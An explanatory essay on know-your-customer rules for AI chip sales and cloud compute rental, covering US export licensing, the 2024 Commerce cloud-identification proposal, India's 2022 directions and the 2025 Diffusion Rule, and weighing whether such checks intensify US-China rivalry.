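# Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute and AI chips, and whether they escalate US-China technology competition

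## How export licences differ from customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power legally require companies that sell AI chips, or rent out time on them, to identify their customers. Typically, the company must also verify who owns the customer and keep or report the record. Some versions also require it to ask what the customer is training. American officials and legislators have proposed several such rules since 2024, mostly with China in mind. The rules add to an older system of export licences, which requires sellers to get the government's permission before supplying certain chips to certain buyers.

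One objection to this structure is that it prompts China to build its own chips, withhold things the United States needs, or become more aggressive generally, and so worsens the rivalry it is supposed to manage. Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on the instrument, since a licence requirement can shut out a buyer who might only have to complete paperwork for a customer check.

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which makes chips a convenient place for a government to intervene. Egan and Heim (2023) report in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and that most developers rent compute because they cannot practically run their own data centres. Software and research papers cross borders easily, but the best chips are expensive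 physical objects from a handful of firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, partly with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian technology with military uses, justifies the chip controls on security grounds, citing dangers including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

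### What triggers a licence

The default in American export law is permission. Under BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter of the Export Administration Regulations that sets out the general prohibitions, a person may ship without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. Five facts settle whether they do, and BIS's *Part 732* puts them as plain questions. What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? And what else do they do? (That last question concerns people who finance or forward goods for, say, a weapons programme.)

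What the item is depends on its entry in the Commerce Control List. AI chips fall mainly under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip entry, which now relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, take its peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

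989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same TPP as the 16-bit calculation. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from getting below the threshold by quoting speeds in a different number format. Nvidia's advertised speeds are double these because they assume a shortcut for data with many zeros, which TPP ignores. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the class for the most powerful chips, at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower figure if its performance is high for its area. The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800.

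BIS makes licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in an order, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, so a thousand H100s count as 15.8 million. For comparison, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of 12 million. That is roughly 760 H100s.

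For most goods, the exporter looks up the destination country on a chart, and an X in the relevant column means a licence is required. A Chinese company can easily get round this by taking delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore, so since November 2023 the requirement for AI chips has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. The seller needs a licence to ship anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in 2026 that this still applied. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains that exporters had begun to question whether it did because a later rule had moved part of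 the requirement to a different section and BIS had then stopped enforcing that later rule.

These rules matter largely because they also cover some goods made outside America. A foreign product is subject to them if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also be subject to them if a foreign factory made it with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from American technology. Practically every advanced chip plant, including TSMC's, depends on such equipment.

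When a sale needs a licence, the exporter must apply and wait for a decision. BIS's published definitions describe an interagency committee with voting members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, among others. Under the same definitions, BIS refuses a licence by sending a letter with its reason, then denying the application 45 days later unless the applicant gives an answer that BIS accepts. Each licence requirement has a review policy that sets how favourably officials treat applications, and BIS can change that policy without changing the requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so sellers still had to apply but had some prospect of approval.

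### The Entity List and the "knowledge" standard

A supplier can need a licence because of who the buyer is, even where the item and the country would not require one. The main tool is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations attached to *Part 744* of BIS's regulations, which covers end users and end uses. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation controlled American items, and BIS usually refuses. Because the list works by name, a supplier can check it in minutes, but a listed company can set up a new one under a different name almost as easily. BIS warns exporters to watch for new customers whose senior managers or engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or who order something designed for a customer now on the list. In September 2025 it also told exporters who know that a customer has listed owners to work out how much of the customer those owners hold.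 BIS suspended that duty in November 2025, and the suspension is set to run to 9 November 2026.

Many of the rules on end users and end uses apply only to a seller who acts knowingly, so the definition of knowledge matters a great deal. BIS defines it to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. This wording has been in export law since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, and also appears in the American law against bribing foreign officials, where it covers companies that pay through agents and deliberately avoid asking questions. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have come closer to punishing mere carelessness, but the regulations still have the old wording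 in 2026.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance requires less checking than its title suggests. If nothing about an order looks wrong, the seller may generally take the customer's word and has no duty to verify it. A seller who sees a red flag must look into it, and then either resolve it, drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. BIS's examples of red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally involve financing, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Telling sales staff not to ask questions is no defence, and one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

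This leaves a gap in the licensing system. The licence requirement for AI chips depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, which shell companies can hide, but a seller has no general duty to investigate if the customer seems plausible and the order ordinary. BIS has narrowed this gap by treating uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag in itself, particularly for advanced computing items, but someone still has to notice the uncertainty. KYC rules in the stricter sense require the seller to check even when nothing seems suspicious.

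### Customer checks in banking

The stricter sense comes from finance. American banks have long had to help the government trace dirty money, under the Bank Secrecy Act and later the USA PATRIOT Act, and Egan and Heim take that system as their model. A bank must run a programme for identifying customers, assess the risk each one presents, and examine the riskier ones more closely. It must also identify and verify beneficial owners, the people who actually own or control a company, even if its papers name someone else. The Treasury's definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The bank must keep monitoring customers after they open an account, because their behaviour may change, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that serves as regulator, investigator and intelligence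 unit.

This system has worked less well than its reputation suggests. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums across days and accounts, a practice known as "structuring" that Congress eventually made a crime. More recently, shell companies have been a problem for FinCEN.

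The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, compared with a 2024 federal budget of $229 million for FinCEN. The larger figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and has no incentive to underestimate. Even if the true figure were half that, private firms would still bear nearly all of the cost.

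Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, which rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations, whereas TPP measures speed. Providers can easily calculate the total because they already bill by the chip-hour. Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of what the compute is for. It would then watch for use that did not fit the statement and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

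The customer's stated purpose is the hard part to check. Training a new model and running an existing one both use chips heavily, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest judging purpose by the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours of use, none of which requires seeing that data. A developer could also split a project among several providers, the equivalent of structuring in banking, and antitrust law may limit what those competitors can tell one another.

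### The two instruments side by side

| | Export licence | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, with other departments | The seller or cloud provider, under rules the government writes |
| When | Before the item moves | Before service starts, and for as long as it lasts |
| On what evidence | The application, plus whatever the agencies know about the buyer | Company papers, owners, stated purpose, pattern of use |
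| Who bears the cost of an error | Wrong refusal: the seller and an honest buyer. Wrong approval: the public, since the chips are gone | Wrong refusal: an honest customer and the provider. Wrong acceptance: the public, and the provider too if it faces a penalty |
| What the government learns | The details of every sale for which someone applies | Whatever providers must report, or records on request |

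Officials with access to intelligence decide whether to grant a licence, but they see only the deals that someone brings to them, and smugglers do not apply. A customer check covers people who would never have approached the government, but it leaves the decision to a company that earns money by accepting the customer. The Bank of Boston episode suggests that much depends on penalties, since banks filed few reports for more than a decade and then filed many under the same law once ignoring it became expensive.

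Customer checks vary in how much they tell the government. If providers only have to keep records, investigators can search them once they become suspicious, whereas a provider that must report could warn officials that an unknown company has just rented more compute than any known model required. Egan and Heim hope for this kind of early notice. Exporters already keep transaction records for five years, so a rule that added only record-keeping would give the government little new information, except about customers who rent.

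### Renting what one may not buy

Those customers were largely outside the licensing system until late 2026. The regulations govern "items", which BIS defines as commodities, software or technology, and rented computing time is not in any of these categories.

BIS took this position well before large AI models existed. An inquirer asked in October 2008 how the regulations applied to grid and cloud computing, and BIS (2009) replied that they did not cover the service of supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not become an exporter when a user sent results abroad, and it did not have to ask about the user's nationality. However, software or unpublished manuals that the provider sent to the user could still count as exports. A provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries,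 or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the inquirer had told BIS that providers cannot see which applications their customers run, so a provider would seldom know that its service was being used this way.

Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use on a seller's server without downloading them. The user sends data in and gets data back, so no software leaves the country. Even foreign government agencies that would have needed a licence to receive certain encryption software could use it without one, as long as it stayed on a server in the United States.

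In 2024, an AI developer in Beijing that wanted a thousand H100s delivered there needed a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused. Delivery to the developer's subsidiary in Singapore also required a licence, because the parent was based in Beijing. But the developer could rent a thousand H100s from an independent data centre in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence, unless the rental was known to be for weapons or military-intelligence use. Export law did not require the data centre to ask who the customer was. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this freedom directly to the two opinions. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, points out that cloud companies had based their compliance on it for nearly twenty years.

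The US government moved to close the gap in stages. In 2025 BIS warned that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training could trigger the existing rules on military-intelligence and weapons uses, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by someone who never takes possession of them. The November 2026 rule narrowed the gap although the bill had not become law. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment.

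Egan and Heim opposed closing the gap with a blanket ban. They argue that the seller loses control of a chip once it is sold to China, and its owner can pool it with others for any purpose. A cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access. They also argue that a ban would lose American cloud companies business while China concentrated on its own chips or found access elsewhere. The argument about control seems right, but they pass quickly over the fact that a customer who has finished training can download the model and keep it after the provider closes the account. Cutting off access is most useful in the middle of a long training run, and only if the provider knows who is renting.

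### Checks that keep a customer and checks that exclude one

A customer check alone does not determine who may buy. The same certificate of incorporation and ownership chart can be grounds for accepting a Chinese company or refusing it.

Some customer checks allow sales that a ban would block. In January 2026, BIS dropped the presumption of denial for certain chips, subject to conditions. One, according to the Federal Register text, is that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. A Chinese buyer whose supplier gets a licence on those terms receives American hardware. Egan and Heim's scheme mostly takes the same approach. It would require a licence before Entity List companies could rent compute above the threshold, and would monitor other customers. In 2024, Commerce also proposed making cloud providers identify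 their foreign customers, without a general ban on serving Chinese ones.

Other checks enforce a ban and exclude the customer. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres must trace ownership to find companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and they need a licence to serve those companies above the threshold. If a company identified this way gets no licence, it loses access and has the same reasons as any company under a chip ban to hide its ownership, look for another supplier or switch to Chinese chips. The argument that KYC rules push China towards self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign chips and chip-making tools with its own, is therefore much easier to make about these checks than about checks that let the customer stay. For those, the argument has to rest on the burden of disclosure, or on the customer's fear that a supplier who knows its identity can more easily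 cut it off later.

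## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover only the few customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence. They suggest setting the first threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer over the threshold could afford to comply.

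The compute threshold would have to change over time. Training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months, so after three years the largest models would need 8 to 64 times as much compute, and a threshold fixed in 2023 would cover many ordinary developers. But algorithms also improve, so a dangerous model may eventually need far less compute than GPT-4 did. Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They give no rule for balancing the two trends, and a single threshold may not be able to both catch dangerous models and exclude ordinary developers.

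Above the threshold, providers would keep records on every customer and report those who fit a "high-risk" profile. Suggested signs of high risk include board members with significant ties to a country of concern, managers affiliated with its research institutions, and funding from an unclear source. Almost every Chinese AI company would fit the profile, but a report would not by itself end a customer's access.

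Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to read the reports. It would draw on expertise from BIS, FinCEN and outside researchers, since officials would know less about the technology than the companies they regulate. The unit could make spot checks and pay employees who report violations. The United States would also seek matching rules abroad, starting with countries that host many data centres, and eventually set up a standing body like the one that writes international standards against money laundering. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, although Egan and Heim would rather rely on goodwill.

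They call this approach more precise than a chip ban because a provider keeps control of its chips and can leave small users alone, whereas an export rule has to stop even a few advanced chips that would pose no strategic problem by themselves. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, by Heim and Egan, makes the same case for aiming controls at the heaviest users. It also makes a commercial argument that bears directly on China's self-reliance: developers who rent American compute come to depend on American software such as Nvidia's, and have less reason to build their own. That seems right for a company that expects its access to last, but one that expects to lose access has strong reason to prepare for that even while it is renting.

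### What Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the government's own proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI added requirements for reports on foreigners who train large models and for identity checks by foreign resellers of American cloud services.

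The proposal carried out both orders. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that because controlled chips sit in American data centres, "we also have to think about closing down that avenue".

The identity checks covered any service on which customers can run software they choose, including free trials, with no size threshold. Commerce interpreted this to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. Each American provider would have to write a Customer Identification Program, a document describing how it collects, checks and stores customers' details.

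Before opening an account for a foreigner, the provider would need at least:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account, with the time of each visit

This list omits the customer's purpose, though Egan and Heim had wanted at least a general statement of it. Commerce also left out national identity numbers as too burdensome. Providers could choose how to verify identity, with or without documents, so long as they formed "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If the check failed, the provider would follow its own written procedure, which had to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify to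 Commerce every year that the programme was up to date.

The same checks would apply to beneficial owners, defined as in banking, with a 25 percent ownership threshold. Foreign resellers would also need identification programmes, and the American provider would be responsible for them. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

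But the duties applied only to American providers and their resellers. Commerce said that an American provider's foreign subsidiary did not count as an American provider. The proposal would therefore not have affected a Beijing developer renting from an independent data centre in Malaysia.

A provider could be exempt from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse, but it would still have to report AI training. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting the exemption, and could revoke it at any time. Voluntarily helping law enforcement or joining a consortium to share data on abuse would count in a provider's favour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of how such a consortium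 might work.

The Secretary could also order providers to cut off or restrict a foreign person who had shown a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could do the same to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction if a "significant number" of people there used or sold the services for that purpose. An order would last up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have 180 days before they had to act on it. Nationality alone was not grounds for either measure. Still, American officials had accused Chinese state hackers of major intrusions for years, and a Chinese customer could reasonably have expected the jurisdiction-wide power to be used eventually to cut off customers in China.

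### A start-up from sign-up to report

Rembulan, a fictional start-up in Jakarta, builds Indonesian-language models. In March it applies for an account with an American provider. It gives the details listed above and names two beneficial owners, the founder who runs it and an investor from Shenzhen who holds 30 percent. It would not have had to name a passive investor with 20 percent. The provider checks both owners' passports and the Indonesian company register. The proposal does not require the provider to reject Rembulan because of the Shenzhen money, and for the next year, while the company rents a few dozen chips, the provider has no reason to report it to Commerce.

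On 1 June of the following year Rembulan signs a contract for 25,000 H100s to train a much larger model. Whether this triggers a report depends on a technical threshold that Commerce had left to later rules. Suppose that it had settled on 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the 2023 order (which also had a condition about the size of the cluster, ignored here). Large training runs might achieve 40 percent of an H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second:

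25,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

If the contract runs for 120 days, Rembulan will cross the threshold. The provider has 15 calendar days to report to Commerce, so the report is due by 16 June. The report repeats Rembulan's identity and payment details and gives the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates and the type of chip. The provider knows most of this from the order, but it would have to ask Rembulan how it protects its trained models from theft and whether anyone has gained unauthorised access to them in the past four years.

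If Rembulan had bought through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider would have had until 1 July to tell Commerce. The proposal would also cover a contract that started small and grew past the threshold.

There is no waiting period, so training starts on schedule while officials read the report. They can ask for more information, and the provider must answer within 15 days. If they found that Rembulan was attacking American networks, they could order the provider to close its account, but the provider would have 180 days to comply and could lawfully let the whole run finish. The maximum civil penalty for the provider, however, is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. At $2 per chip-hour, Rembulan's contract is worth $144 million, so failing to report it could cost the provider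 up to $288 million.

### The objections

In September 2021, BIS asked for comments on that year's order and received 21. The 2024 proposal received 522, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

The most serious legal problem was the Stored Communications Act, which protects records held by companies that store or process data for the public. The government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant under the Act to make such a company hand over a customer's name, address or means of payment. The AI report would have given the government this information without requiring any of them. Salgado and Litt (2024) raised the conflict in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* a few days before comments closed, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, focused its filing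 on the same problem. Litt had been the intelligence community's top lawyer, so the objection also came from someone with national-security experience.

Commerce could have avoided the conflict by leaving the records with providers until an investigator obtained a subpoena. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that having providers keep the records raises no problem under the Act. But officials would then learn of a training run only if they already suspected the customer, and the report was meant to give early warning. To keep automatic reporting, Commerce would probably have needed Congress to change the law.

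Americans would also have had to prove their identity, because a provider can't identify its foreign customers without checking the people who claim not to be foreign. A driving licence doesn't prove that someone isn't foreign, since foreign visitors can get one, so providers would have had to rely mainly on passports and green cards. Cloud companies would have accumulated copies of these documents, which would have attracted the hackers the rule was aimed at. The Center suggested that providers destroy the evidence promptly after confirming that a customer was American, and that they keep less data on foreigners, for less time. That seems sensible, and it would not have weakened the AI report.

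Government and industry estimates of the cost of compliance differed widely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, partly because it did not know whether 25 firms or 1,837 would have to comply. The top figure is about $93,000 a firm. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and other mostly small companies, cited a member's estimate that a smaller firm would spend a year of engineering time and more than $1 million just to set up a programme. It also contrasted Commerce's estimate of $39 and 20 minutes per customer with a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review.

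That survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and a bank's review of a corporate client goes deeper than anything Commerce asked for. A better answer is that the cost hardly matters for large customers, since even $4,500 is less than a hundredth of one percent of a $50 million training run. But that answer defends Egan and Heim's scheme, which suggested light checks for everyone and thorough ones near the frontier. It doesn't defend the Commerce proposal, which applied the same identity checks to a foreign student renting a small server as to a large customer.

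Commerce's estimate of its own costs also seems unreliable. It puts the cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200, but it assumes that two officials would each spend ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour, which comes to just over $1 million.

Several critics thought the checks would fail even if they cost little. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, argues that hackers get around such checks with stolen cards, shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order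 and promote good security practice instead. These objections are strong for hackers, who need only a cheap server for a few days, but much weaker for someone who needs thousands of linked chips for months. A purchase of that size normally goes through a sales team that wants to know who is paying, so a stolen credit card would not work, though a shell company might still get through.

So the proposal's two halves deserved separate treatment, though commenters disagreed about which should go first. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends proceeding with the identity checks alone until Commerce has worked out which AI models the proposal covers. The argument about hackers instead supports dropping the universal checks and keeping the ones for large training runs. Microsoft publicly called for customer checks on advanced AI in 2023,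 but it asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from this version, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

ITIF expected law-abiding foreign customers to switch to other clouds rather than let the US government learn what they were training, and expected the European Union to retaliate in some form. France already kept American providers out of some sensitive work because American law can reach data they hold abroad. Egan and Heim argue that customers had few alternatives. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for a major training run, most of them owned by American technology companies. They concede that this would not last if the United States acted alone, and no other country had rules matching the Commerce proposal. The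 effect on the rivalry with China depends on where customers go. A Chinese developer that moves to a Malaysian cloud full of Nvidia chips is harder for American officials to see but still depends on American hardware, while one that moves to a Chinese cloud running Chinese chips adds to the demand China needs to become self-reliant.

Finally, a developer could split its work among providers so that none saw enough to report, or stay just under the threshold, as ITIF warned. Egan and Heim argue that frontier training needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so chips scattered among providers are a poor substitute, and that most customers will be either far below the threshold or well above it. They propose that providers set alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find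 the customers they share without revealing the others. The argument about fast links was good in 2023, but it weakens as developers get better at training across distant sites. The Commerce proposal also had no way to add up a customer's use across providers.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

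President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That removed the instruction behind the AI report and the definition of the models it covered. But the identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place. That order also mentions people who sublet cloud services, so Commerce could probably have kept some version of the reseller checks, but it could no longer easily justify the part that dealt with AI. BIS turned to the export regulations instead, beginning with its 2025 warning about training AI models for Chinese companies.

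### India's directions of 2022

India has had a broader rule in force since 2022. On 28 April of that year CERT-In, the national computer emergency agency, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to record who their customers are. They must keep each customer's validated name and address, ownership structure, assigned internet addresses and purpose in hiring the service. The rule covers Indian and foreign customers of any size, and providers must keep the records for five years after a customer leaves. They must give the records to CERT-In on demand, but they don't have to report AI training automatically, as the American proposal would require.

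VPN companies reacted first. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India within about two months. ExpressVPN and Surfshark continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines abroad, so Indian investigators gained nothing and customers kept nearly the same service. American critics predicted this kind of flight, but it was most likely among VPN companies because they sell anonymity. The large cloud providers stayed, and Amazon announced $12.7 billion of further cloud investment in India in May 2023.

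It is much harder to tell whether the directions reduced abuse. CERT-In's count of security incidents rose from about 1.4 million in 2022 to about 2 million in 2024, but the directions also required companies to report incidents within six hours, so part of the rise may be due to better reporting.

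## Customer checks as a condition of buying AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 proposal could not apply to an independent data centre in Malaysia, but that data centre still had to buy its chips from Nvidia, and BIS could set terms for the sale. From January 2025, BIS tried several kinds of terms, most of which depended on buyers knowing who their own customers were. Nvidia reportedly added its own rule in 2026.

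### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended largely on the destination, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and Australia, were exempt from the limits. The rule barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. About 120 other countries, including India, Poland and Malaysia, could buy chips up to a cap.

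The cap was about 790 million TPP per country for the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

India had the same allowance as Malta. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards it, so the cap would hardly have affected universities and ordinary businesses. But it was tight for anyone who wanted to train frontier models, since Elon Musk's xAI already had about 100,000 H100s in one data centre in Memphis.

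A data-centre operator could exceed the cap by becoming a validated end user, a company that BIS vets in advance and then allows to import chips without a licence for each shipment. An American or allied operator could get one approval for most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its computing power in the United States and the exempt countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Operators from the capped countries could apply for one country at a time, and approval would give them a larger allowance than the ordinary cap.

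The approval came with security requirements for the sites where operators kept the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists these requirements as one of the rule's three main parts. Operators had to meet the standard that American agencies demand of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to tell BIS about their customers when they applied, and let American officials inspect their sites. An operator that rented chips to a barred Chinese developer could lose its approval, and for a company with data centres in a dozen countries, that loss would far exceed the revenue from one customer. This gave operators a stronger incentive to check their customers than anything in the 2024 proposal, and it applied to foreign operators too.

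The rule also addressed the problem that a cloud customer can download a finished model and keep it. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. A cloud company that trained such a model for a foreign customer might then have needed a licence to hand it over.

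Companies never had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given them 120 days, until 15 May 2025, and a full year for some of the conditions on data centres. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. Many of the capped countries were on good terms with Washington and resented being placed in the second tier. Microsoft warned that these countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This warning applies the self-reliance argument to third countries, but it assumes that China had good chips to spare for export.

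According to Miller & Chevalier, the controls returned to their December 2024 form, which allowed sales to many countries and set strict limits on China and others. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

### Eleven warning signs

On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS told sellers what to look out for instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags to the general ones about bakeries and freight forwarders:

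- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- It received some before then, but its orders rose significantly afterwards.
- It gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use.
- It has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs from the others in a suspicious way.
- The seller can't find out where the chips will end up, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
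- The named recipient is a bank, mail centre, freight forwarder or other business with no obvious use for so many chips.
- Its address matches or resembles that of an organisation on the Entity List or a similar blacklist.
- The supposed user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping depot.
- The buyer's address is in a country to which advanced chips need a licence.
- The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
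- The customer rents out compute, and does not or cannot confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China.

The first two signs together cover almost every company that joined the AI boom after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A seller who took them literally would investigate nearly all its customers. BIS may have wanted that, but signs this broad give a compliance department little help in deciding whom to investigate first. The sign about power and cooling seems much more useful, because a shell company can't fake an electricity supply as easily as it can buy a cheap website.

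A seller who sees one of these signs must look into it, as with any red flag. Under the guidance, the seller should find out when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed statement of where the chips will go and who will use them. The seller should also ask the data centre to confirm in writing that it can run the servers and that the user is authorised to operate there. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site themselves or send an independent auditor.

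Data centres that can supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips deserve extra scrutiny, because they could train large models for Chinese companies. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts could run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling. The November 2026 rule on remote access later set its threshold at 760 H100s, roughly a tenth of that number.

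The last sign on the list goes beyond what the law then required, because cloud companies abroad could still rent chips to Chinese developers for civilian work. The guidance also suggests that sellers get cloud companies to declare that they are not giving anyone access to train any models for companies headquartered in China. A&O Shearman notes that earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American cloud providers.

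Disclosing Chinese customers raised a red flag even if the provider had broken no rule, and the seller then had to look into what those customers were training. A provider that hid them by signing a false declaration would get its chips sooner, unless someone checked the declaration.

The checks are recommendations, so skipping one is not an offence in itself. But if the chips end up with a forbidden user, officials can treat an ignored warning sign as evidence that the seller knew, and the seller faces civil or criminal penalties. BIS says it may also put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, even if they have violated no regulation. A cloud company that depends on American chips would probably fear being listed more than a fine.

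### The terms for selling H200s to China

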